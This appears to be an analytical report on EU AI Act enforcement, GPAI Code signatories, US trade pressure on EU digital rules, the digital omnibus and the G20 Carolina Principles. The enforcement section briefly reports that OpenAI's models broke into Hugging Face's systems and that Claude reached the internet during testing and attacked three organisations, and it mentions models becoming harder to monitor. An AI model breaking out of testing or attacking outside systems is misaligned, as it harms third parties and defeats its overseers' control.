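The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, along with smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs in Germany and Pleias in France. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers.

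Some companies signed with open reluctance. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports a statement in which xAI said it "supports AI safety" but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as overreach. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said Google would sign but warned that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe. He was concerned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Anthropic was more positive and said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability.

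Google shared much of Kaplan's criticism and signed anyway, which shows that a large American developer could dislike the Code and still accept it. Its criticism gives the handicap claim some support, because Google expected harm even though it had little to gain from quarrelling with Brussels. The signatures show only that these companies preferred signing to the alternative, which included closer supervision, and do not prove that compliance costs little.

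The US government drew a harsher conclusion and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. Meta's refusal weakens that accusation, because the Commission did not penalise Meta for it or keep its models off the market. The prospect of more questions and less leniency put pressure on companies to sign, but that is much milder than compulsion.

Meta was also reluctant in the United States, where the Trump administration was pressing it in June 2026 to submit its AI for federal review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major American developer that had not yet agreed. The American reviews and the European Code differ in many ways, but the episode suggests that Meta's objection to outside scrutiny went beyond how the Code was drafted.

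### Enforcement since August 2026

The GPAI duties applied for a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, a law firm's blog). These powers cover Meta as fully as any signatory. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, must already comply, but models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027.

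The AI Office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some accounts place them in September because the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing on 1 September (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He thinks the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code has become the standard even for companies that rejected it.

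Virkkunen described two sets of questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. They had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or ignored earlier, informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protected their models from theft, how they monitored use after release and how much access they gave to external evaluators. External evaluation is the subject on which the Code asks for more than the wording of Article 55, so companies can face questions about it even if they refuse to sign.

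Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. The Commission listed only 22 signatories, counting xAI, so at least nine of the 30-odd companies that received copyright questions must not have signed. Meta may not have been one of them, because it had published a training summary for Muse Spark, but it could still have received a request if it had left informal questions unanswered. Virkkunen said that some providers of advanced models received no request because they had been in close contact with the Commission for months, which suggests that the Commission takes cooperation into account whether or not a company has signed.

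Two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have faced the most serious scrutiny. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had sent both companies questions early that month. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

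The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents occurred during testing. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but lawyers have contested whether the Act reaches that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both companies are American, which may strengthen the discrimination claim politically, but this is weak evidence of discrimination because the Commission is asking about particular break-ins that the companies themselves disclosed.

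Not all European businesses want a lighter touch. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained after the Hugging Face break-in that Europe's response had been "silence". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes the complaint and gives one reason to expect slow progress: the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Small technology companies are among those that Kaplan said the Code would stunt. He mentioned their need for access to good models, but not their need to know that the models are safe to build on.

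His prediction about frontier models is hard to test so soon after enforcement began. The leading American developers still offer models in Europe, which is evidence against a severe effect on deployment. Their staying is little evidence of how the rules affect development, because nobody knows which models European companies would have built under looser rules.

Meta has not publicly changed its position. Soares confirmed at the end of July 2026 that Meta had not signed, and it was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories in September. No public report shows that the Commission has opened a formal investigation into Meta under the GPAI rules. The Code has no closing date for signatures, so Meta could still join, and it could then withdraw at any time.

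## US trade and diplomatic pressure on EU rules, August 2025 to December 2026

The EU and the United States published a joint statement on trade on 21 August 2025, 19 days after the GPAI duties began to apply. The United States capped its tariff on most European goods at 15%, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU's concrete promises on digital barriers were small. It would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge services such as Netflix for carrying their traffic, or put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement does not mention the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA, and the Commission said it had kept its digital laws out of the deal.

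American officials raised the subject again many times over the next sixteen months. Their threats were nearly always about the DSA, the DMA or competition fines, and rarely about the AI Act.

### The threats of 2025

Four days after the joint statement, President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation" or "Digital Markets regulations". He named no country, but the phrases match the titles of the DSA and the DMA. He said such measures "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" and exempt China's largest technology companies entirely, as quoted by ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. The Commission, France and Germany immediately called the threat a violation of Europe's sovereignty, according to the Atlantic Council. Trump was wrong about China, since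 TikTok's owner ByteDance is a gatekeeper under the DMA and the shopping sites AliExpress and Temu have the heaviest duties under the DSA.

In September the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion over its advertising technology. The Commission based the fine on general competition law, which is decades older than the DSA and the DMA. The Hill reported that Trump threatened to respond under Section 301, a provision of US trade law that lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign practice and impose tariffs in response.

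Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the most explicit offer during a visit to Brussels on 24 November. He said the United States would deal with its 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium if the EU took a more "balanced" approach to its digital rules. He also wanted the EU to settle its outstanding cases against American companies, which suggests that he had competition law and the DMA in mind more than the AI Act. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, called the offer blackmail.

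In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). On 16 December the US Trade Representative accused the EU of "discriminatory and harassing" lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives, and threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named nine: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

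The list of companies Washington threatened was odd because it included some that agreed with it about regulation. Spotify's founder had co-written the letter of August 2024, and Mistral had backed the "Stop the Clock" letter. In a Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung interview in July 2025, the chief executives of SAP and Siemens had called for revising the AI Act, and Siemens' Roland Busch said he had not signed the "Stop the Clock" letter because it did not go far enough. Restricting Mistral's American business would also have harmed Europe's best-known AI developer more directly than most of the disputed rules.

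### The Google fine of July 2026

The two sides talked for a few months. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, published in June 2026, quoted him and set out how to investigate the DMA if the talks failed.

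In July a group of American lawmakers wrote to Trump asking for a Section 301 investigation into the DMA and the DSA, arguing that enforcement fell disproportionately on companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* that the Commission has always rejected that description. ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories from the House of Representatives on the letter.

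Two days after the press reported the letter, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Of this, €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million was for restricting how app developers direct users to cheaper offers outside Google Play, according to Brandsit's *The dispute over Google could trigger another trade war* (2026). On 24 July, Trump replied that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation" into the "robbing" of American companies, according to Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*. The European Parliament had approved the trade deal only a month earlier, according to Argus Media's *US levels new tariff threat against EU* (2026).

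Before an investigation can start, the USTR has to publish a notice defining its scope and then take comments, although some reports treated the announcement itself as the start. TrendForce (2026) found that these steps were still pending on 27 July. The investigation had apparently still not begun by early November, when *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) said only that Trump "spoke" about launching one.

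The USTR also moved against the EU that autumn on other subjects. Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* describes an inquiry into the EU's carbon tax on imports. In November the USTR (2026) announced Section 301 findings against 14 economies, including the EU, over excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Neither case concerns digital law, so news of Section 301 tariffs on Europe does not by itself show that Washington has acted on its complaint about tech rules.

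### Do the rules discriminate?

The discrimination claim has mostly been about the DSA and the DMA. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an ITIF paper (Nagrath, 2026), applies it to the AI Act.

Nagrath argues that most of the Act's costs fall on GPAI models and high-risk systems, and that American companies supply most of both in Europe. Seven of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold are American, and only one is European. American chatbots account for more than 95% of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese ones for 0.03%. Nagrath concludes that American companies will pay most of the compliance costs, while their Chinese competitors can spend the money on other things.

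The second part is about fines, which the Act caps at a share of a company's worldwide turnover, including turnover from business unrelated to AI. Nagrath's example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year and about $13 billion a year from AI, less than 5% of the total. She concludes that a fine can far exceed the revenue from the AI product involved.

The highest ceiling, 7%, applies only to banned practices. For Microsoft it would be about $19.7 billion, one and a half times the company's $13 billion in worldwide AI revenue. The 3% ceiling for breaches of the GPAI duties would be about $8.5 billion, roughly two thirds of that revenue, though it could still exceed what Microsoft earns from AI in Europe. The $13 billion figure dates from January 2025, and Microsoft's AI sales have grown quickly since.

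These are maximum fines, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the GPAI rules. The DMA gives some idea of what to expect. It allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, but the €890 million that angered Trump was about 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The formula does not single out American companies either. The same percentages apply to Siemens, which also earns most of its revenue outside AI. EU competition law has long capped fines by worldwide turnover too, and the Commission used it to fine the German truck maker Daimler about €1 billion in 2016. Small GPAI developers can face a higher ceiling than Microsoft as a share of revenue, because the maximum fine is never below €15 million, which is 15% of revenue for a start-up with €100 million in revenue.

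Nagrath is right that American companies will bear most of the cost, but whether that is discrimination depends on what the word means. If it means treating similar companies differently because of their nationality, her evidence doesn't show it, since a Chinese or French developer with the same model and the same European customers would have the same duties. If an unequal total burden is enough, almost any rule for an industry that American companies dominate discriminates against them. A better case would show that the EU set a threshold to catch American companies and spare comparable European ones. This is more plausible for the DMA, whose size thresholds catch mostly American companies, than for an AI Act threshold measured in computing operations.

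The discrimination claim is also hard to reconcile with the handicap claim, because a law that burdened American developers and spared European ones would normally help the European ones compete. Both claims can be true if the law harms European customers, who would get American products later or at a higher price. The two claims still call for different remedies. Exempting American companies from the AI Act would end the discrimination Nagrath describes, but Mistral would still have to comply with rules that its largest competitors could ignore.

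### The digital omnibus on AI

The EU loosened the AI Act during this period. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI. A separate proposal on data law would make it easier to rely on legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI on personal data. The main change to the AI Act was to delay the high-risk duties, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted them to start once it had confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. The Parliament and the national governments preferred fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

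The Council, which represents the EU's governments, gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the original deadline. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the other changes. Machinery is no longer directly subject to the Act, although the Commission can add AI requirements to the law on machinery. The Commission can also limit the Act's application where other product laws, such as those on medical devices or toys, already contain similar AI requirements. National authorities have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. The changes also clarify the AI Office's powers over systems built on a provider's own GPAI model, with exceptions for fields such as policing and banking.

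Some of the changes made the Act stricter. A new ban, applying from December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers also gave providers less extra time to make AI-generated content identifiable than the Commission had wanted.

There is some evidence that the EU proposed the omnibus in response to US pressure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, shortly before the proposal, that a senior EU official had said Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. The Commission has denied acting on American orders and presents the omnibus as part of a wider simplification programme that began in February 2025 with rules on corporate sustainability.

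A coalition of 127 civil society organisations called the two digital proposals the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In January 2026 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had earlier criticised the drafting of the Code of Practice, published a comparison that matched passages in the proposals with requests from large technology companies. The comparison shows that these companies got things they had asked for, but it doesn't establish that their requests were decisive, because European companies had asked for some of the same things.

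The timing of the Commission's proposal suggests that its causes were more European than American. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a "partial regulatory rollback" in May 2025, three months before Trump's tariff threat. The "Stop the Clock" letter, the Polish and Czech calls for a pause and Draghi's speech all came before the proposal. On 18 November, the day before the Commission published it, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties. They did so at a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty, which aimed to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology.

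The simplest explanation for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an approved standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were still unfinished that November. Without them, companies would have had to work out for themselves what counted as adequate data quality or human oversight. This also explains why the omnibus delayed the high-risk duties but not the GPAI duties, since GPAI providers already had the Code of Practice.

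American pressure doesn't explain that choice well. The GPAI duties fall mainly on American developers, and the US Mission had objected to the Code, yet the EU kept both. It also kept enforcing the DSA and the DMA, the laws that Trump and Lutnick attacked most. The exemption for machinery suits European manufacturers. American suppliers of high-risk systems gain from the delay too, and the threat of a trade war may have made governments more willing to compromise. But most of the omnibus would probably have happened without Trump.

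Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, argues that announcing strict rules and then delaying them damages the EU's credibility as a rule-setter without giving it the scale, capital or technological autonomy it needs to compete. If finance and a divided single market matter as much as Draghi says, a later deadline will do little to close the gap.

### The Carolina Principles

In September 2026 the US government turned from threats to persuasion when it hosted a meeting of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Stan (2026) reported on the opening day, in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, that the US wanted members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave "theoretical and hypothetical harm" alone. Zuckerberg and Ek had made a similar argument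 two years earlier.

The ministers endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) on 2 September. The final text does not call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies, although *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes a unanimous agreement that does. In the section on adoption, ministers "aim to" apply existing sector-specific rules "where appropriate", confine new regulation to gaps that existing law cannot adequately address, and consider the cost of delaying a technology. The principles are non-binding, and the ministers call on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty".

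Lutnick said that all G20 members, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles. The EU is a member in its own right, and Virkkunen attended for the Commission. The text itself is written in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". That wording may reflect the situation of South Africa, which Trump had said he would not invite to America's G20 meetings.

The EU could sign the text without giving up the AI Act. The preference for sector-specific rules is an argument against a single law covering many sectors, and the omnibus had already moved a little towards such rules in its treatment of machinery and other products. But the ministers' accompanying statement (G20, 2026) also supports "risk-based approaches", which is how the Commission has always described the Act. The US government can quote the text against future European laws, but the text doesn't require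 anyone to repeal existing ones.

Virkkunen used the meeting to dispute the idea that Europe regulates and America does not. "The differences are not so big when we look at it in practice," she told Axios, as quoted in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). She said that Europe regulates in advance, while American protections often come through court cases, and that US states already have hundreds of their own rules. Stan gives the example of a settlement with 51 attorneys general in which Meta agreed to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day.

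That settlement resembles the DSA more than the AI Act. California's 2025 law on frontier models would be a better example for AI, because it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as the EU's Code does. Virkkunen's comparison still leaves out timing, which matters to companies. Where protection comes through the courts, a company can launch a product first and argue later. Even if the two systems end up with similar rules, American users may get new products sooner, but they may also suffer the harms that lead to the court cases.

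AI law and platform law were also beginning to overlap. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA and gave OpenAI four months to comply. US attacks on the DSA are therefore now also directed at rules that cover ChatGPT.

### Pax Silica, the G7 and the midterms

Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on the AI supply chain, gave Washington another way to influence the EU. Its leader, the State Department official Jacob Helberg, spoke of "real material policy and philosophical differences" with the EU over software and AI. Julia Hess of the Berlin think tank Interface said in Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* that the US was pressing the EU to relax its rules to qualify for membership.

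The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026 with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI intact (Brussels Report, 2026), so repealing them was evidently not a condition of joining. France had objected to the pact as colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Supporters answered that Europe makes too few advanced chips to manage alone and would have more influence as a member.

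Washington then sought to turn the US-led AI alliance into a wider economic security pact, which it wanted partners to endorse in San Francisco on 15 November. On 12 November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had raised concerns about vague definitions, the use of the term "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate. AI policy was central to this dispute, unlike most of the tariff disputes.

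Europe also failed to win US support for its own approach. That autumn, France proposed that the G7 coordinate safety evaluations of advanced models and share information about risks and incidents through a high-level working group. The Trump administration blocked the plan, according to Echikson and Bologa.

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many of them had campaigned for AI safety rules. The Commission renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, and von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening, though it would take time, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Jim Jordan, the Republican whose committee held hearings on European "threats" to American speech, will lose his chairmanship. But Trump keeps his veto and most of his power over trade, including Section 301. A Democratic Congress is more likely to move towards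 Europe's position on AI safety than to defend the DMA, the law behind the most recent tariff threat.

The G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), and will consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption. Negotiators had not yet agreed on the summit's declaration in early December. In RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026), published on 4 December, a Russian envoy said there were disagreements over several sections of the draft.
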